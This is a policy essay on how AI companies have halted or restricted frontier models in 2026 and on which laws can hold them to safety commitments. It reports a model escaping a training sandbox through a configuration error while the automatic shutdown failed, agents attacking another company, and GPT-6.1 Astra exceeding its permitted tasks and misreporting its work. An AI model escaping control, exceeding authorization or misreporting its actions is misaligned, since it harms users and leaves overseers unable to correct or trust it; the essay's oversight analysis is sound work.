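OpenAI paused training for the second time after a model in training escaped on 20 September. The model used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and the automatic shutdown failed. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covered at most the run that had set off the alarm, but the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. During the pause, OpenAI argued in its post on safety cases that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November it was describing training without live internet access as the responsible approach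 for frontier models, and had built Control Room, a service that automatically stops research jobs.

This was the best designed of OpenAI's pauses. The company said early on what it had to finish before restarting, and the pause led to lasting changes. It also shows that the August repairs had guaranteed little. OpenAI had spent weeks isolating its research systems and had restarted its largest run on the understanding that the new requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a model got out through a gap the company had missed, although this time the monitor was running and detected the escape.

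Anthropic's six-week delay of pretraining, announced on 30 November, looks similar but may not belong with these cases. Anthropic said it had made the decision independently of any security incidents, according to TechCrunch, as cited by InfoCom. The delay suggests that the company was not satisfied with its protections, but Anthropic did not identify a safeguard that had missed a threshold.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

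The closest case to a halted release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform without checking with the user.

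Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and on telling users about its work. The model had improved on what Mint describes as laziness, a tendency to give up when a task gets hard. This improvement may be connected to the authorization problem, since a model that has learned to keep going when it meets an obstacle may treat a missing permission as another obstacle. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and OpenAI accepted a less persistent product for the time being.

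Nobody outside OpenAI knows what level of alignment it required, since its framework sets no measurable threshold. The standard may have been the previous model, since GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have failed by getting worse in some respects. Requiring each release to be at least as well aligned as the last would be simple and hard to evade, but it would assume that the model already on sale is good enough. The UK institute's findings about GPT-6 Astra gave some reason to doubt that. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra in use, and on 29 September it added a new product built on that model, always-on agents called *dots*, to the system card.

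It is also unclear whether OpenAI halted this release or cancelled it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned not to launch the model, but to use its base for further training toward later GPT-6 versions. But in its post of 18 November, OpenAI gives the model as an example of holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, which sounds like a halt. OpenAI has not published what result would lead it to release the model.

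The decision deserves some credit because OpenAI announced it on the eve of its developer conference, the same day Anthropic launched a competing model. But it is weaker evidence about misuse safeguards than it may seem. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work harms paying customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Those customers don't notice when a filter lets 4% of attackers get help with biological weapons. OpenAI therefore had less commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra than the imaginary company has to release its model.

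### Whether rules or judgment produced the halts

Anthropic's decision in May 2025 followed more directly from a rule written in advance than any of the others, but it did not halt any work. The decisions that did were mainly matters of judgment. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for Astra during development and before release, which shaped the August decisions, but it did not specify which work to stop or for how long. No published rule required OpenAI to stop training for two weeks, to extend the September pause to all of its most capable models, or to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

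These cases count against the view that discretion leads to bad releases, because people with discretion chose to stop, and sometimes stopped more than a rule would have required. A defender of discretion could add that a rule written in 2025 would probably not have covered the actual problem, since few people would have thought to write one about a model that contacts a chatbot through a configuration error.

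OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be cautious, however. Its agents had just attacked another company. Florida's attorney general was suing OpenAI and wanted a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee had scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the week OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Another incident would have harmed the company far more than usual, and the same leaders might be less willing to accept a two-week delay after a year without incidents. OpenAI had also used its discretion less cautiously before, when it ran the July hacking test without a monitor because it had underestimated the model.

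The halts were also short. They lasted two weeks, three weeks (for the largest run after the August warning about Astra) and eleven days, all less than the six weeks the imaginary company needs to fix its filter. GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, but OpenAI could keep selling its predecessor. No company has yet faced a year of safeguard repairs while a finished, profitable model sat unused, which is when a promise to halt would be most expensive to keep.

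### Has restricted release become the usual answer?

Anthropic restricted a model before OpenAI did. In April 2026, it gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work, because of the model's hacking abilities. It wanted better safeguards against dangerous cyber output before offering models of this class widely. According to the model's system card, the restriction did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so this decision was also a judgment call.

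The two companies faced similar problems with Mythos Preview and Astra, and both chose a restricted release. A model's hacking ability can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers reach them, and many defenders work for organizations whose identity an AI company can check. A restricted release also brings in some revenue and lets the company learn how the model behaves in use. For these reasons, it looks more attractive than a full halt to almost everyone involved.

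Two cases are too few to establish a standard practice, and restricting access to vetted customers works only when the danger comes from the customer. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the danger came from the model itself, which would have exceeded its instructions for a vetted bank as readily as for anyone else, and OpenAI held it back entirely. Restricting access might still limit the damage in such a case, because fewer users would give the model fewer chances to misbehave, but it would not remove the cause.

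Restricted access also tends to widen. OpenAI planned from the beginning to expand Daybreak in phases, and wants to allow more advanced defensive work through "more precise safeguards" and stronger verification. It has not said what test result would permit each expansion. If each organization in the program had a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one did so would be about 5% with 50 organizations and over 99% with 5,000, even if no single expansion had looked reckless. The conditions for expanding access are therefore as important as the conditions for ending a halt.

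### What the record leaves out

All of these cases are public because a company disclosed them or they harmed someone who noticed. A company that releases a model even though a filter missed its target has little reason to announce it.

Nobody can work out from the known cases how often companies halt when a safeguard falls short, because companies may not announce every case. Suppose that companies discover twenty shortfalls in a year, halt in response to five, accept the risk in the other fifteen, and announce only the halts. The public sees five shortfalls and a halt in response to each. It would see the same thing if companies had halted all twenty times but fifteen of the halts lasted only a few days each and seemed too minor to announce. The number of announced halts is therefore weak evidence of how careful a company is.

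The record may be far from complete. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is an allegation, and an incident differs from a failed test before a release. But if the number is even roughly right, outsiders have heard about only a small part of what went wrong.

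The assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November may learn more. Their initial work focuses on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they could miss a weak misuse filter on a public product. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would at least know that something is missing, which they normally can't learn from a system card.

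The table sets out the main cases. OpenAI has not named the people who decided on its training pauses.

| Case | What fell short | Was the threshold fixed in advance? | Who decided | What the company halted or limited | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Nothing that Anthropic reported; it could not rule out dangerous biological ability | Yes, though Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days earlier | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the policy | Nothing; it released the model with stronger safeguards | None needed |
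| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Safeguards against misuse of its hacking ability | No, the restriction did not come from the policy | Anthropic | Access, to selected organizations | Better cyber safeguards, with no published figure |
| OpenAI training, July to August 2026 | The sandbox, and a monitor that was not running | No, OpenAI wrote the new requirements during the pause | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning; the largest run until 28 August | Meeting the new requirements, plus more evidence of alignment |
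| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Security controls and cyber safeguards for a possibly Critical model | The capability threshold, yes; no published figure for the safeguards | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | Some development, parts of the release, and access to the strongest cyber functions | A finding that the safeguards were sufficient |
| OpenAI training, September to October 2026 | Network isolation and the automatic shutdown | Partly; the 30-minute rule covered at most the affected run | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Validated fixes and more adversarial testing |
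| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Staying within its authorization and reporting its actions honestly | OpenAI referred to a bar but has not published one | OpenAI | The October release | None published |

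## Who can hold a company to its commitment?

In each of these cases the company itself decided whether to halt. If the imaginary company promised a filter that stops 99% of attackers, then released its model with the one that stops 96%, someone outside management would have to object. That person would need the power to do so and a promise clear enough to enforce.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

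The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from such models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a voluntary way to meet that duty. Under Measure 4.2, a company that signs the Code may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the systemic risks are "determined to be acceptable". Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and reassess the risks.

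Under Commitment 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces, signatory companies themselves set the criteria for an acceptable risk, judge whether their model meets them, and decide whether to proceed. Before putting the model on the market, they send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, but they don't have to wait for its approval.

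Two provisions limit the company's discretion. Signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, so if other companies' filters stop 99% of attackers, the AI Office can ask why this company's filter stops 96%. Following the Code also does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act, so the Commission can reject a company's finding that its risks are acceptable.

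Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to act on such a disagreement. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also recall models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can therefore do what Measure 4.2 leaves to the company, but it has to investigate first, and a model may have been on sale for months by then.

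So far the Commission has been gathering information from AI companies. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about agents that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had been reporting incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Formal investigations of both companies are expected in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

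Those investigations may depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it doesn't. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A company that releases a model with a weak filter could not argue that the model was still in testing, because it would already be on the market.

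A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in July 2025, has the same duties under the Act and faces the same fines, but it may show compliance by other appropriate methods. Because the company never promised to follow Measure 4.2, the Commission would have to show that it had failed in its general duty to reduce systemic risks, not just that it had breached that measure. The company would have to defend its methods without an agreed text to rely on.

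### California makes the company's own words binding

California took a different approach with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which came into force in January 2026. The bill added *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires large frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches a list of topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the mitigations it applies.

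The law specifies which topics a company must address but leaves the content to the company. It does not require a safeguard threshold or a promise to halt. A developer can comply by describing a process in which its leaders weigh all the evidence, roughly as xAI's current framework does.

If the company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law also forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. They may change their frameworks at any time if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. So the imaginary company could lawfully lower its target to 95% just before a launch, unless its own framework delays such changes, as the model clause does.

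### Why the precise promise is easier to breach

Hazel and Rowan are invented companies, both subject to SB 53. Hazel has adopted the model clause, with its 99% threshold, while Rowan has adopted the vague one, which promises "appropriate safeguards". Both have a filter that stops 96% of attackers, and both release their models anyway.

The attorney general can prove Hazel's breach with the framework and the test report. To prove Rowan's, he has to persuade a court that a 96% filter is not appropriate, and Rowan will find experts who think it is. Suppose that, once he knows the test score, he has a 90% chance of winning against Hazel and a 5% chance against Rowan. Hazel is then eighteen times as likely to pay, even though both companies have put the public in the same danger.

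Even if Hazel keeps its commitment, it loses $200 million by delaying its model for six weeks while Rowan sells, and neither company has broken the law. Hazel's lawyers could therefore properly advise it to adopt Rowan's wording.

The $1 million fine is far too small to keep either company from releasing, since it is half a percent of what the delay costs. The total could grow if a court treated each day or each customer as a separate violation. With a 90% chance of losing, Hazel would have to expect more than 222 violations for the fines to outweigh the delay. A company found to have broken a safety law might also lose customers, but that risk again falls mostly on Hazel. SB 53 may currently do more to change how companies write their frameworks than which models they release.

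Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a dispute of roughly this kind. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. It could do so because anyone can see whether a company has published a document. Accusing OpenAI of failing to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would have been much harder.

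xAI also fits the pattern, since it dropped both of its numerical limits within six months of SB 53 taking effect. But this is one company, and it had other reasons to drop them, including criticism of both measures.

### Audits and minimum content

An audit is an obvious remedy, but its effect depends on what the auditor checks. Suppose the attorney general has a 30% chance of learning about the 96% score without an audit and a 90% chance with one, and that a proven breach costs $1 million.

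| Legal requirement | Hazel's expected fine | Rowan's expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with your own framework | $270,000 | $15,000 |
| The same, with a yearly audit | $810,000 | $45,000 |
| The same, with an audit and a required numerical threshold | $810,000 | $810,000 |

The audit alone triples the gap between the two companies. Rowan's framework is so vague that an auditor who checks only whether the company follows it will find almost no breaches. The audit therefore makes precise commitments riskier, while vague ones remain nearly as safe as before. The gap closes when the law sets minimum content for the frameworks, in this case by requiring both companies to publish the same kind of threshold.

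Requiring minimum content also has a weakness, because a company that must publish a threshold can choose one that is easy to meet. Somebody would have to judge whether 99% is high enough for a filter, and regulators know less about filters than the companies do. The EU's Code sets some minimum content, since it calls for measurable tiers of capability, but it leaves signatories much more freedom to decide how good their safeguards must be.

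Even in the last row, releasing is cheaper. A company with an 81% chance of paying the fine would prefer the delay only if the fine were at least about $247 million. The EU's maximum fine for a large developer is of that order, but California's is not. Lawmakers could also reduce the penalty for a company that reports its own breach of a precise rule, which would ease Hazel's position without helping Rowan.

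California may yet require more detailed frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the level of detail as one of the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A company that already makes fairly detailed promises has a commercial reason to want its rivals bound to equally detailed ones.

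### New York and Illinois

New York nearly adopted a direct rule on deployment. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it on condition that lawmakers amend it. The March 2026 amendment substantially overhauled the law and brought it close to California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

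That overhaul appears to have removed the bar on deployment, since California's law has nothing like it. Large developers will still have to implement, publish and follow their own frameworks from January 2027, as Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* summarises it, and to make disclosures and report incidents. The amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, as Morrison Foerster notes. Lawmakers also left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

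The loss of the bar matters because it would have applied equally to Hazel and Rowan. "Unreasonable risk" is vague too, but a court would have decided what it meant, and a company could not have escaped the bar by promising less. The act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office might be able to demand more specific frameworks, which could partly make up for the loss.

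Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement starts in January 2028, and California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

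SB 315 also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But the audit mainly checks the company against its own framework, so it has the problem in the middle row of the table. The audit is also yearly, so a weak filter that takes six weeks to repair could appear and be fixed between two audits. If the company released the model in the meantime, the auditor would report this long after customers and attackers had started using the model.

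The federal government may challenge all three state laws. An executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) names New York's and California's laws as possible prime targets.

### Suing under older laws

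California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims public nuisance and unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He wants court orders against OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

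The penalty per violation is far smaller than SB 53's, but a court order could change what a company is allowed to do. Vague commitments also protect a company somewhat less under this route. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive. Under that theory, Rowan could be liable for giving the public a false impression of its safeguards, even though it never gave a specific number.

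Bonta's suit against OpenAI concerns how the company developed and tested its models, and he calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when Bonta filed. It would be harder to win a similar case over a filter whose failure had not yet hurt anyone.

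Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems or got around their controls. The groups want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That halt would be far broader than any the companies have promised, and a judge would find it easier to enforce a single published threshold.

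### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for less. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

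The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, and its layers deal with finding and repairing faults. Under its text, a company could apparently release a model with the 96% filter, report the fault to its board committee and work on a repair while customers used the model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump himself described the approach as "self-policing".

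### Checks inside and beside the company

Outside authorities usually get involved late. The people who could act in the week the filter scores 96% work for or with the company, and few of them can stop a release.

| Check | Can it stop a release? | Can it delay one? |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors, or a committee with delegated power | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | In one narrow case, by withholding approval | Otherwise only through the directors it helps to choose |
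| Risk officer | Only if the framework requires the officer's consent | Usually, by refusing to sign or asking for more tests |
| Internal or outside auditor | No | No, it reports |
| Embedded outside evaluator | Only if the company's rule requires a certificate | The same |
| Whistleblowing channel | No | Only if whoever receives the report acts on it |

A board has the most power, because the chief executive answers to it. OpenAI's board can reverse decisions by the company's leadership, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. The committee also has some legal backing, because the binding agreement Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 requires a committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates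 OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from managers, which weakens their oversight. Before the Challenger launch, the people with the authority to stop it had not heard about the constraint on the seals.

Anthropic's trust has less direct control over the decision. It must approve a risk report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that rivals already create. If Anthropic judged a weak filter good enough without mentioning rivals, the trust would have no direct vote. It could try to put more cautious directors on the board, but that would affect later releases more than this one.

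A risk officer is closer to the decision and can act faster. In the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored for SaferAI, the Responsible Scaling Officer shared the final decision with the chief executive, which looks like a veto if both had to agree. But an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss may hesitate to use it. Most companies' written policies do not give anyone the job of objecting. Ten of the twelve companies scored fairly well on their decision protocols, but the median score for a risk executive was 0%.

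Embedded evaluators see more than an ordinary auditor because they work inside the company while the decision is still open. The evaluators OpenAI admitted in November can publish findings the company dislikes, which may embarrass it into reconsidering a bad release. Virkkunen told ECO that some outside testing of very capable models is already compulsory in Europe. None of this gives the testers a veto. The model clause would give them one, because the company could not release without their certificate, but only if the company chose to bind itself.

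Whistleblowers matter most when everyone else has agreed to deploy. California's SB 53 protects employees who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who saw a safety filter's score might not be protected. Illinois's SB 315 adds confidential channels and protections, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

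An employee at Hazel who reported the release would have a simple case, because breaking the published framework itself violates SB 53. An employee at Rowan with the same test report would have to argue that a filter that stops 96% of attackers endangers the public, and would risk their career on a judgment the company's own experts had already rejected.
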